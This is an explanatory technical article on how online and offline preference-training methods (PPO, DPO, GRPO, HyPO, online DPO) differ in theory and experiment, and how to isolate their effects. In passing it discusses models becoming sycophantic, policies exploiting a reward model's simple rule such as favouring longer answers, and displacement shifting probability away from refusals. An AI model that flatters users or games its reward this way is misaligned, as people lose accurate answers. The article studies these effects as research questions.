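# On-policy and offline preference optimization: does the choice of algorithm change how a language model generalizes and what side effects it acquires?

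## Preference training with and without fresh samples

In preference training, developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one a person or another AI system prefers, and adjust a language model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. This stage follows pretraining on a very large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. The original form of preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

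Preference training methods fall into two families. Online methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), generate and score new responses throughout training. Offline methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train on a fixed set of response pairs without generating new ones. In both families, the model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of method affects the finished model's behaviour.

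A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. For example, *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF shows the poems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote in February 2025 for the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". In one of them, a goldfish circles a small round bowl and expects new joys every day. If an annotator prefers that poem, it becomes y_c and the other becomes y_r. The pair doesn't include a score, the annotator's reason, or any measure of how much better the chosen poem is.

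### Through a reward model and PPO

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number to maximize, so the older route begins by turning comparisons into scores. It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a hidden strength and derives from two strengths the probability that one beats the other. With r(x, y) as the strength, or reward, of response y to prompt x:

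P(y_c beats y_r) = exp r(x, y_c) / ( exp r(x, y_c) + exp r(x, y_r) ) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula above comes from matching players in games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it is not obvious why the formula should carry over to language models, where annotators compare only a limited number of responses, and each with only a few others.

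The reward model is a network, usually a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training minimizes −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over all the pairs. If the network gives the chosen poem 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on their difference.

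Next comes the policy. The goal is to maximize

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is an average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y that the policy π itself produces. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), so it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift. Without it, the policy could wander off to strange text that happens to score well.

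PPO pursues this goal in a loop, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 4*. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. The reference model computes the probability of every token in the same text, and the program subtracts β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities from the reward, token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* is the estimated return minus that prediction, so it is positive where the estimated return exceeds the prediction. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers that of tokens with a negative one, and starts the loop again with new responses.

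The "proximal" in PPO's name refers to a limit on each update. PPO divides a token's current probability by its probability under the snapshot of the policy that wrote the batch. Once this ratio has moved past 1 by more than a set margin, typically 0.1 to 0.2, in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update. The snapshot changes with every batch. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a separate reference model, which normally stays fixed. Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a common range for β, the penalty's coefficient.

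PPO does not use the annotator's pair of poems directly. The pair has already influenced the reward model's weights, and PPO uses that model's scores for new poems that no annotator has compared. PPO also needs a lot of memory, because the policy, value model, reference model and reward model must all be loaded at once. If each has seven billion parameters, their weights take up about 56 gigabytes, not counting the additional memory needed for training.

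### Straight into the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for pursuing the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

Suppose first that the reward function r is known. The KL-regularized objective then has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model, reweighted to favor responses with higher reward. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 between two poems multiplies the odds of the higher-reward poem over the other by e², or about 7.4. This policy is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

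Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which rules out using the formula directly. But one can solve it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and Z(x) is the same for both responses because it depends on the prompt alone. So it cancels. What remains is a probability for the annotator's choice in terms of two language models. Replace the unknown π_opt with the policy in training, π, ask for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

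L = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

averaged over the dataset. This is the reward model's loss again, with β log( π / π_ref ) in the place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues gave their paper the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" for this reason.

The goldfish pair shows how the loss behaves. Say the reference model gives the chosen poem a log-probability of −60 and the rejected poem −55, so that before training the rejected poem is about 150 times more likely. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Both log-ratios are therefore zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, whatever the reference model happened to favour. After some training the policy gives both poems −58. The calculation with β = 0.1 then runs:

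- chosen: −58 − (−60) = +2
- rejected: −58 − (−55) = −3
- margin: 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5
- loss: −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474

The loss has fallen by about a third, although the two poems are still only equally likely under the policy, because the loss depends on how far the policy has moved relative to the reference model. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen poem and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). The sigmoid factor has dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, so pairs that the policy already orders well relative to the reference have less and less influence.

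Suppose the policy had instead given both poems a log-probability of −62. The log-ratios would be −2 and −7, and the margin and loss would still be 0.5 and 0.474. But the chosen poem would now be about seven times less likely than before training, and the probability lost by both poems would have gone to responses outside the pair. Lambert describes this in *Lecture 6* as a subtle risk of the method, because the loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, and both can fall while the gap widens.

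PPO and DPO also apply the KL penalty differently. PPO computes a penalty for each fresh response, so it keeps measuring how far the policy has drifted on the text it currently generates. DPO doesn't measure this, because its β is part of the loss on the fixed pairs. Lambert calls the resulting KL distance "static", since the dataset and the choice of β determine the optimum.

DPO is simple and takes little compute. The core of its loss is four lines of code, and because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be cached before training. DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, but people didn't find settings that worked well until that autumn. It is still in use. Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025, was trained with DPO after SFT, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 also used a version of it. Lambert thinks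 DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### GRPO, RLVR and online DPO

Comparisons of PPO and DPO often include a few other methods. SFT is the simplest baseline. On the goldfish pair, it would raise the probability of the chosen poem and would not use the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an online method similar to PPO, but it doesn't use a value model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6 each. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

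Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) differs from RLHF in the source of the reward. As Wolfe explains in *GRPO++*, RLVR replaces the reward model with a deterministic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. GRPO is a common choice of algorithm for RLVR, but PPO would also work. Many RLVR runs drop the KL penalty.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with pairs of responses generated by the policy during training. In the version used in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. For mathematics problems, a checker replaces the reward model, and the program pairs a randomly chosen correct answer with a randomly chosen incorrect one. It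 skips the prompt if the answers are all correct or all incorrect.

### Online is not the same as on-policy

Online DPO shows that a loss function and a way of collecting data can be chosen separately. This is easy to miss because people often use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the terms in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. They call training *online* if it continues to collect new data and *offline* if it works through a fixed dataset. They call it *on-policy* if the current policy wrote the responses and *off-policy* if the responses came from another source, such as another model, a person or a much older version of the same policy.

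A fixed dataset can start out on-policy. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes both responses to each prompt, and people then label them. DPO on these pairs is offline because no new responses are collected during training, but at the first step the responses come from the model being trained. They become less representative of the model's outputs as training changes it. The pair of goldfish poems, by contrast, is off-policy from the start for any model other than the two that wrote them. Many DPO datasets likewise contain responses from a mixture of other models, and experiments that use them test something different from experiments on a model's own samples.

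Online runs are seldom perfectly on-policy. PPO commonly takes one to four gradient steps on a batch before discarding it, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the model that generated the batch. In large systems, one group of processors generates responses while another updates the weights, so the generating model may lag one or more steps behind. Lambert notes that even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Engineers accept these mismatches because waiting for exact agreement leaves expensive hardware idle, and slightly stale samples usually do no harm.

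Lanchantin and colleagues varied the staleness of the samples while keeping the loss function the same. In their experiments, the model that writes the responses receives a fresh copy of the weights every s updates. The DPO run is fully online at s = 1 and what they call semi-online at s = 5, 10 or 100. If the weights are never copied over, it is ordinary offline DPO on the starting model's own samples.

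A comparison of PPO and DPO may vary the loss, the source of the responses, or both. Lambert argues in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the choice among DPO-like losses matters far less than the initial model and the data. That does not settle how much fresh samples matter.

Suppose two teams start from the same SFT model, with the same preference pairs and the same β. One trains a reward model and runs PPO, which updates the policy on thousands of poems it generates itself, each with a score extrapolated from the annotators' choices. The other runs DPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the recorded poems and affects all other text only indirectly. In theory both methods have the same optimum, and they provably reach it under certain idealized conditions. In practice the trained models might still behave differently, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalizes outside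 its training data compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward.

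## What theory predicts when both methods use the same data

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both must reach it under a few assumptions. Real training runs violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and researchers disagree about which violation explains why online methods often do better in practice.

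### When the two routes must agree

A policy can score a response, as a reward model does, by summing the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens. The theorem's central assumption is that reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of scoring functions. This is somewhat plausible because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer. The theorem also assumes exact optimization, which means that each training stage finds the best possible solution for its data.

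The simplest version leaves out the reference model and rewards the policy for entropy, or randomness, instead of using PPO's penalty on KL divergence. The proof then has three steps.

1. The reward model and the directly trained policy minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss, on the same pairs, over the same set of scoring functions. They therefore arrive at the same function, and the reward of any response equals its log-probability under the directly trained policy.
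2. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is the one closest, in KL divergence, to a distribution proportional to exp(reward).
3. The exponential of a log-probability is a probability. So that distribution is the directly trained policy itself, and the reinforcement learning stage simply returns it.

With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the policy that minimizes the DPO loss over all policies. It doesn't depend on the number or variety of pairs. But if several scoring functions fit the pairs equally well, the theorem only shows that the two methods have the same set of solutions, not which solution each method will reach.

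Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. Under the data-processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it. A reward model trained on the original pairs therefore adds no new human preferences when it scores fresh responses. Going through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling responses from it.

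This argument depends on where the labels come from. If people, a stronger AI judge or a mathematical checker score the fresh responses, their scores add new information and give an online method an advantage that has little to do with its loss function. The inequality also leaves out how well a learner with limited data and computing power uses the information it has. Swamy and colleagues found a clear advantage for online training in summarization experiments that used the same original preference pairs for both methods, so at least one of the idealized assumptions must be wrong in practice.

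### One comparison and three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beats B. Here are the reference model and two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Near policy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
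| Far policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so both DPO margins are β log 9. With β = 0.1, each policy has a loss of 0.589, down from 0.693 for the reference model. Any policy with the same nine-to-one ratio has this loss, whatever probability it gives to C.

The KL divergence does depend on C:

- near policy: 0.81 × log 1.8 + 0.09 × log 0.2 + 0.10 × log 1 ≈ 0.33
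- far policy: 0.09 × log 0.2 + 0.01 × log 0.022 + 0.90 × log 9 ≈ 1.79

The far policy produces C nine times out of ten. A program that samples from this policy will therefore encounter C at once and penalize it, while one that uses the recorded pair will never evaluate C. At β = 0.1, the average penalty is 0.03 for the near policy and 0.18 for the far one.

PPO's outcome depends on the reward for C as well as the penalty. The dataset doesn't supply that reward, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Suppose it gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 0.22, which matches the nine-to-one ratio. The near policy is then exactly optimal if C scores 0.16, and the far policy is if C scores 0.60. This fits the equivalence theorem, because for every policy that satisfies the DPO loss, there is a reward model that fits the pair just as well and leads to the same policy. PPO and DPO can still produce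 different policies, because a reward model and a policy may fill in the missing value for C differently.

### The coverage argument

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this weakness of the DPO loss to a result about coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the responses a policy could produce. The paper measures coverage by the largest ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), assuming that the recorded responses come from the reference model. In the example, a policy that always wrote C would reach a ratio of 10. If the reference model wrote C once in a million responses, the ratio could reach a million.

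They then assume that both methods have learned the true reward equally well, with a mean squared error ε on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the "learned reward" is the one implied by its log-ratios. Up to constant factors, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most:

- for DPO: C_global × √ε
- for the reward-model route: C_local × √ε

C_global is the largest ratio that any policy could reach. C_local is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never greater than C_global and may be much smaller.

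If a reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The reference model has an expected reward of at least −R and no KL penalty, and no policy has an expected reward above R. The optimal policy's penalty, which is β times its KL divergence, therefore can't exceed 2R. DPO has no such limit, because the reward implied by a ratio of probabilities is unbounded.

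Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model never writes the third. A DPO policy can estimate the rewards of the first two almost perfectly and still give both slightly too little probability. The rest goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. A real language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

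The guarantee for the reward-model method is weaker than it looks. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, more than ten times the divergence of the far policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still permits exponentially large probability ratios, which allow large errors. They therefore have to assume that C_local is reasonably small.

Their remedy is hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the usual DPO loss on recorded pairs, samples responses from the current policy, and adds a KL penalty measured on those samples. It needs no reward model or new labels. In the three-response example, the KL penalty would favour the near policy.

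Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing forum posts, with three training runs per setting. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

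HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than published results for PPO. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that poor control of KL divergence explains only part of the gap. They also point to SimPO, an offline method that does well on several benchmarks without an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. Gokul Swamy, J. Andrew Bagnell and Wen Sun also co-wrote the HyPO paper, so they are partly revising their own earlier explanation.

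### Likelihood displacement

In the far policy, the probability of response A has fallen from 0.45 to 0.09, although the annotator chose A and the loss has improved. As in the goldfish example, the chosen response has lost probability to responses outside the dataset, which is known as *likelihood displacement*. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that these unseen responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose together, which here is 0.80.

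*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains why training would move in that direction. The DPO loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's, by a factor of π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x). When A is nine times as likely as B, the loss is nine times as sensitive to B's probability as to A's. As B's probability approaches zero, the upward push on A fades and training mostly pushes B down further. Chosen and rejected responses often share words and patterns, so lowering B tends to lower A too. The "3D" in the title stands for the drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, the degradation into mere suppression, and the dispersion of probability onto unseen responses.

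The gradient imbalance can't fully explain displacement, because the two pushes are equal and opposite when measured in log-probabilities. If a policy had a separate adjustable score for each of the three responses and were trained by plain gradient descent from the reference model above, training would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount. When the ratio of A to B reached nine to one, the policy would be about (0.84, 0.09, 0.06), so C would lose probability. Displacement therefore also depends on the starting probabilities, the optimizer and the parameters that different responses share.

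The same point weakens Yan and colleagues' contrast with reward models. They note that reward-model training pushes the two scores equally hard, but they compare rewards with raw probabilities. A stronger difference is that rewards, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering B's reward doesn't automatically raise C's.

Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses became more likely early in training and then less likely, while the probability of the unseen ones rose. The effect was mildest when both responses in each pair started out fairly likely, as they would if the policy had written them.

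They then trained Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems. GPT-4 gave its top mark to 32.2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers before DPO, 37.1% after DPO on the model's own responses, and 26.8% after DPO on responses from elsewhere. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so the source of the responses mattered much less. The outside responses also differed in quality, since the chosen ones were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B.

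Displacement can be useful if it moves probability to an answer C that is better than A and has more of whatever made A better than B. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the preferred responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely. In another simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, DPO also moved probability to unseen responses, but the data contained no information about whether those were good. A language model is somewhere between these two cases, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which one it is closer to. Displacement could be harmful in safety training, for instance, by moving probability away from refusals.

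### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, a difference they call a *generation-verification gap*. They argue that on problems with this gap, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from few comparisons, while a policy trained directly on the same comparisons has to learn something more complicated.

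They illustrate this with a maze. To learn to judge routes, a model needs some examples in which a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. But it needs examples that show which way to turn at every junction if it is to learn to walk the maze directly from preferences.

The hypothesis is compatible with the equivalence theorem. The theorem lets the reward model and the policy express the same functions, and the hypothesis is about which of those functions a network tends to learn. Neural networks trained by gradient descent often find simple functions first, without needing more data when the network is larger. Training the reward model is therefore effectively a search among simple rewards, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for one of them, whereas DPO searches the whole space of policies. Swamy and colleagues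 prove that, if the networks can represent the relevant solutions, the reward-model route is equivalent to direct training restricted to that smaller set of policies, a restriction nobody knows how to impose directly.

DPO also contains a reward model, as the DPO paper's subtitle indicates, but it builds the reward out of token probabilities. Choosing the next token well requires some estimate of how the rest of the response will go, so learning these probabilities directly means learning the solution to a planning problem as well as the reward. When the reward is learned separately, that planning problem still has to be solved to get the probabilities, but it isn't part of learning the reward.

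If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online training should shrink when responses are very short, when the reward is as complicated as the best policy, or when there is enough data to determine the policy everywhere. It should grow in tasks that need longer planning. In summarization experiments, the advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries and for a reward that required knowing the reference summary. Swamy and colleagues did not directly measure the complexity of a reward model or a policy, and they claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

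### When one model is weaker than the other

The equivalence theorem also fails if the reward model and the policy have different capacities. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for instance, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which method performs better when one of the models cannot represent what it is supposed to learn, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

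| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best policy** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **The policy cannot** | The reward-model route does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

The upper right cell is the clearest case for DPO. Errors in a poor reward model affect every later step of PPO, and DPO avoids this because it doesn't train one. In the lower left cell, the method that trains a reward model learns the true reward and then finds the best reachable policy. DPO instead finds the reachable policy that best predicts the annotators' choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Online DPO doesn't always fix this, even with a carefully designed way of sampling pairs.

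Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both other methods on some problems in the lower right cell. In these problems, the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, but neither can express the right one. A model that can't be accurate on every response does better if it is accurate on the ones it actually writes, and fresh pairs concentrate training on those responses. However, their version of online DPO labels the fresh pairs with the annotators' true preferences, which gives it information the other two methods don't have. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the data-processing argument, and it can't explain an advantage that appears when a reward model trained on the old pairs supplies the labels.

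It is hard to know which cell describes a real training run. Shi and colleagues expect a DPO policy to be more fragile than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score a finished response, but to choose an early token, the policy has to represent the later reward combined with everything the reference model might write next.

The two methods can also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink like k log d / n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d / n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the second rate is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. The faster rate assumes an estimator that searches over possible sets of k features, which quickly becomes impractical. A practical estimator is guaranteed only a rate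 of √(k log d / n). The proof of DPO's slower rate requires n to be roughly d² or more, and by then the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than d / n. The theorem shows that a gap can exist but gives little indication of its size in ordinary training.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another model's scores as the true reward. The reward-model route did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was restricted. Both results match the table. The models are tiny by current standards, but the reversal is a reason not to treat a single PPO-DPO comparison as a fact about the algorithms.

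### Learning from a stronger model

The choice between offline and online training also arises when a student model imitates a teacher. In the offline version, SFT trains the student on the teacher's responses. In the online version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher provides the probability it assigns to them. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found that the online version helps mainly when the student cannot represent the teacher.

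The first experiments used teachers that the students could certainly represent, because each teacher was a copy of its student trained with GRPO. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's responses matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. SFT fell well short when the training data were responses from a much stronger model or the puzzle dataset's own solutions.

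They also proved that offline imitation can fail even with a perfect teacher and a student capable of perfect answers. For example, the teacher might usually solve a problem in a single step that the student can't reproduce, and only once in a thousand answers take a slower route that the student could follow. The student then needs on the order of a thousand times as many examples as it would if the teacher always took the slower route. With online training, the student can try the slower route itself and query the teacher about it.

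But the teacher's answer has to be useful. If the teacher's probabilities reflect style more than correctness, the student may improve its style more than its correctness. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, which scored 25.0% on competition mathematics before distillation. One teacher raised the score to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%.

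*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) adds an exception for when the learner sees only a corrupted version of the teacher. The difficulty of offline imitation can then grow exponentially with the length of the response, while online imitation avoids this. The analogy with preference training is imperfect in either case, because the teacher gives a new judgment on every response, while a reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs adds no new judgments.

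### Behaviour outside the data

The coverage results average over prompts like those in the dataset. If all the preference pairs concern summaries of forum posts, the results don't apply when a user asks the finished model for medical advice. PPO's KL penalty has a similar limit, because it covers new responses only when they answer training prompts. For those prompts, the coverage argument predicts that DPO can drift further than PPO when the pairs are narrow, and that more varied pairs or HyPO's penalty should reduce the difference, but it doesn't predict whether the drift will help or harm.

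The generation-verification hypothesis suggests that if the reward model has learned a simple rule that also holds for medical advice, a policy trained against it may apply the rule there better than a DPO policy would. The risk is that the reward model may also have learned a simple rule like "longer answers are better", and reinforcement learning would then search for policies that are optimal for that rule.

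In Shi and colleagues' account, which method does better on a given behaviour depends on whether the reward model or the policy is weaker for it. If the reward model represents helpfulness well and candour badly, PPO could do better than DPO on helpfulness and worse on candour in the same pair of training runs.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the student could represent the teacher, it forgot little after SFT and did almost as well as the teacher on puzzles unlike the training set. Students trained on responses from a source they couldn't represent generalized worse and forgot more. Training on a fixed dataset therefore doesn't cause forgetting by itself. But the representable teachers were also closely related to the students, so their responses were nearly on-policy, and the experiment can't show whether this or representability explains the difference.

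## How to isolate the effect of the algorithm

Replacing DPO with PPO changes at least eight parts of a training run. If the PPO model is more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, any of the eight changes could be the cause. To attribute the difference to one of them, an experimenter needs two runs that differ only in that part.

| Factor | From DPO to PPO | Runs to compare |
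|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Fixed dataset → current policy | Offline DPO and online DPO |
| Reward | Implicit in the policy's log-ratios → separate reward model | Online DPO with labels from a DPO model's log-ratios, and with labels from a reward model |
| Form of the loss | One comparison per pair → clipped, advantage-weighted update per token | Online DPO and PPO, with the same reward model and prompts |
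| Negative examples | One rejected response in every pair → any token with a negative advantage | SFT on the chosen responses and DPO; or GRPO without and with updates from below-average responses |
| KL penalty | Part of the loss on recorded pairs → computed on fresh responses | DPO and HyPO; PPO with and without the penalty |
| Distinct responses | A limited set, often reused → new ones in every batch | Offline DPO on a small set of the starting model's samples, repeated, and on a large set used once |
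| Prompts | Only those with recorded pairs → any prompt | Online DPO with and without extra prompts |
| Tuning effort | Many cheap trial runs → a few expensive ones | Both methods at default settings, and again after equally large searches |

The comparison between offline and online DPO is the cleanest of these. Swamy and colleagues started both runs from the same SFT model and used the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. The online run drew its pairs from 25 fresh responses to each prompt. They also tuned offline DPO extensively to avoid comparing online DPO with a weak baseline. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, its win rate hardly changed, so extra prompts probably don't explain its advantage on that task.

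Even in this comparison, the labels come from different sources. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of annotators to label the recorded pairs, and a 770-million-parameter model trained on those labels to label the fresh responses. The online labels were therefore a noisier version of the offline ones, which should put online training at a disadvantage. An experimenter can remove this difference by relabelling the recorded pairs with the smaller model.

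Tang and colleagues used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. They avoided PPO because it was designed for the policy's own samples and they saw no clear way to run it on recorded ones. *Humanline* (2025) makes it possible to test a reinforcement learning loss, that of GRPO, on a fixed dataset by treating the chosen and rejected responses as a group of two. If the chosen response earns a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0, their advantages are +1 and −1.

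Some of the other comparisons change more than one thing at once. Online DPO uses only the order of two scores, while PPO uses their size, a value model and clipping. If the two runs behave differently, it takes further runs to find out which of these differences matters. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO's implicit reward also differs from an ordinary reward model in two ways, because it is a sum over tokens and is relative to a reference model. To separate the two, they trained a third model that scored responses token by token without a reference. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was between that of the other two, so scoring by token and adding the reference each made the reward model somewhat worse.

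SFT on the chosen responses is a convenient control for the effect of the rejected ones, but it also changes the form of the loss and drops the reference model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, chose four algorithms to separate negative examples from the source of the responses:

- on-policy, with negative examples: GRPO
- on-policy, without: a version of the simple policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE that gives incorrect responses zero weight
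- offline, with: SimPO
- offline, without: SFT

Another useful control is to swap the chosen and rejected labels while keeping the prompts and responses the same, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. If the behaviour then moves in the opposite direction, exposure alone to the text can't be the cause.

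### Switching the KL penalty on and off

In PPO, an experimenter can remove the KL penalty by setting β to zero, but in DPO this makes the loss the same for every policy, so the model learns nothing. The nearest equivalent for DPO is a loss without a reference model, such as SimPO's, but SimPO also divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses. It is easier to add a KL penalty to DPO, computed on samples from the current policy, than to remove its reference model, and HyPO does this.

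Among online methods, two runs with the same β can still have different penalties. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With r = π_ref / π for a token:

- K1 = −log r
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

Both have the right average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. A program can subtract either one from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss gives no gradient at all on average, because the reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights, and what remains is

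Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training but no effective penalty, at any value of β. Shah and colleagues trained models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and K3 in the reward led to collapse. PPO usually puts K1 in the reward and GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, and both of these choices were stable. They are different penalties, so a comparison of PPO and GRPO at their defaults varies the penalty along with the algorithm.

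Removing the KL penalty is a good way to test whether it explains a difference between methods. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their GRPO models without it and still found less forgetting than with SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that the penalty did not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less, and it ruled out GRPO's way of computing advantages as the cause by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE.

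Runs with and without a penalty also differ in how much they learn. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the runs without a penalty had the largest gains on the training task but forgot substantially. The penalty reduced the gains and did not consistently prevent collapse. A penalty may reduce a side effect simply because the model learned less, so a comparison of side effects needs to include the task scores.

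### What to hold equal

An online and an offline run can't match in every respect, so the experimenter has to decide what they should have in common.

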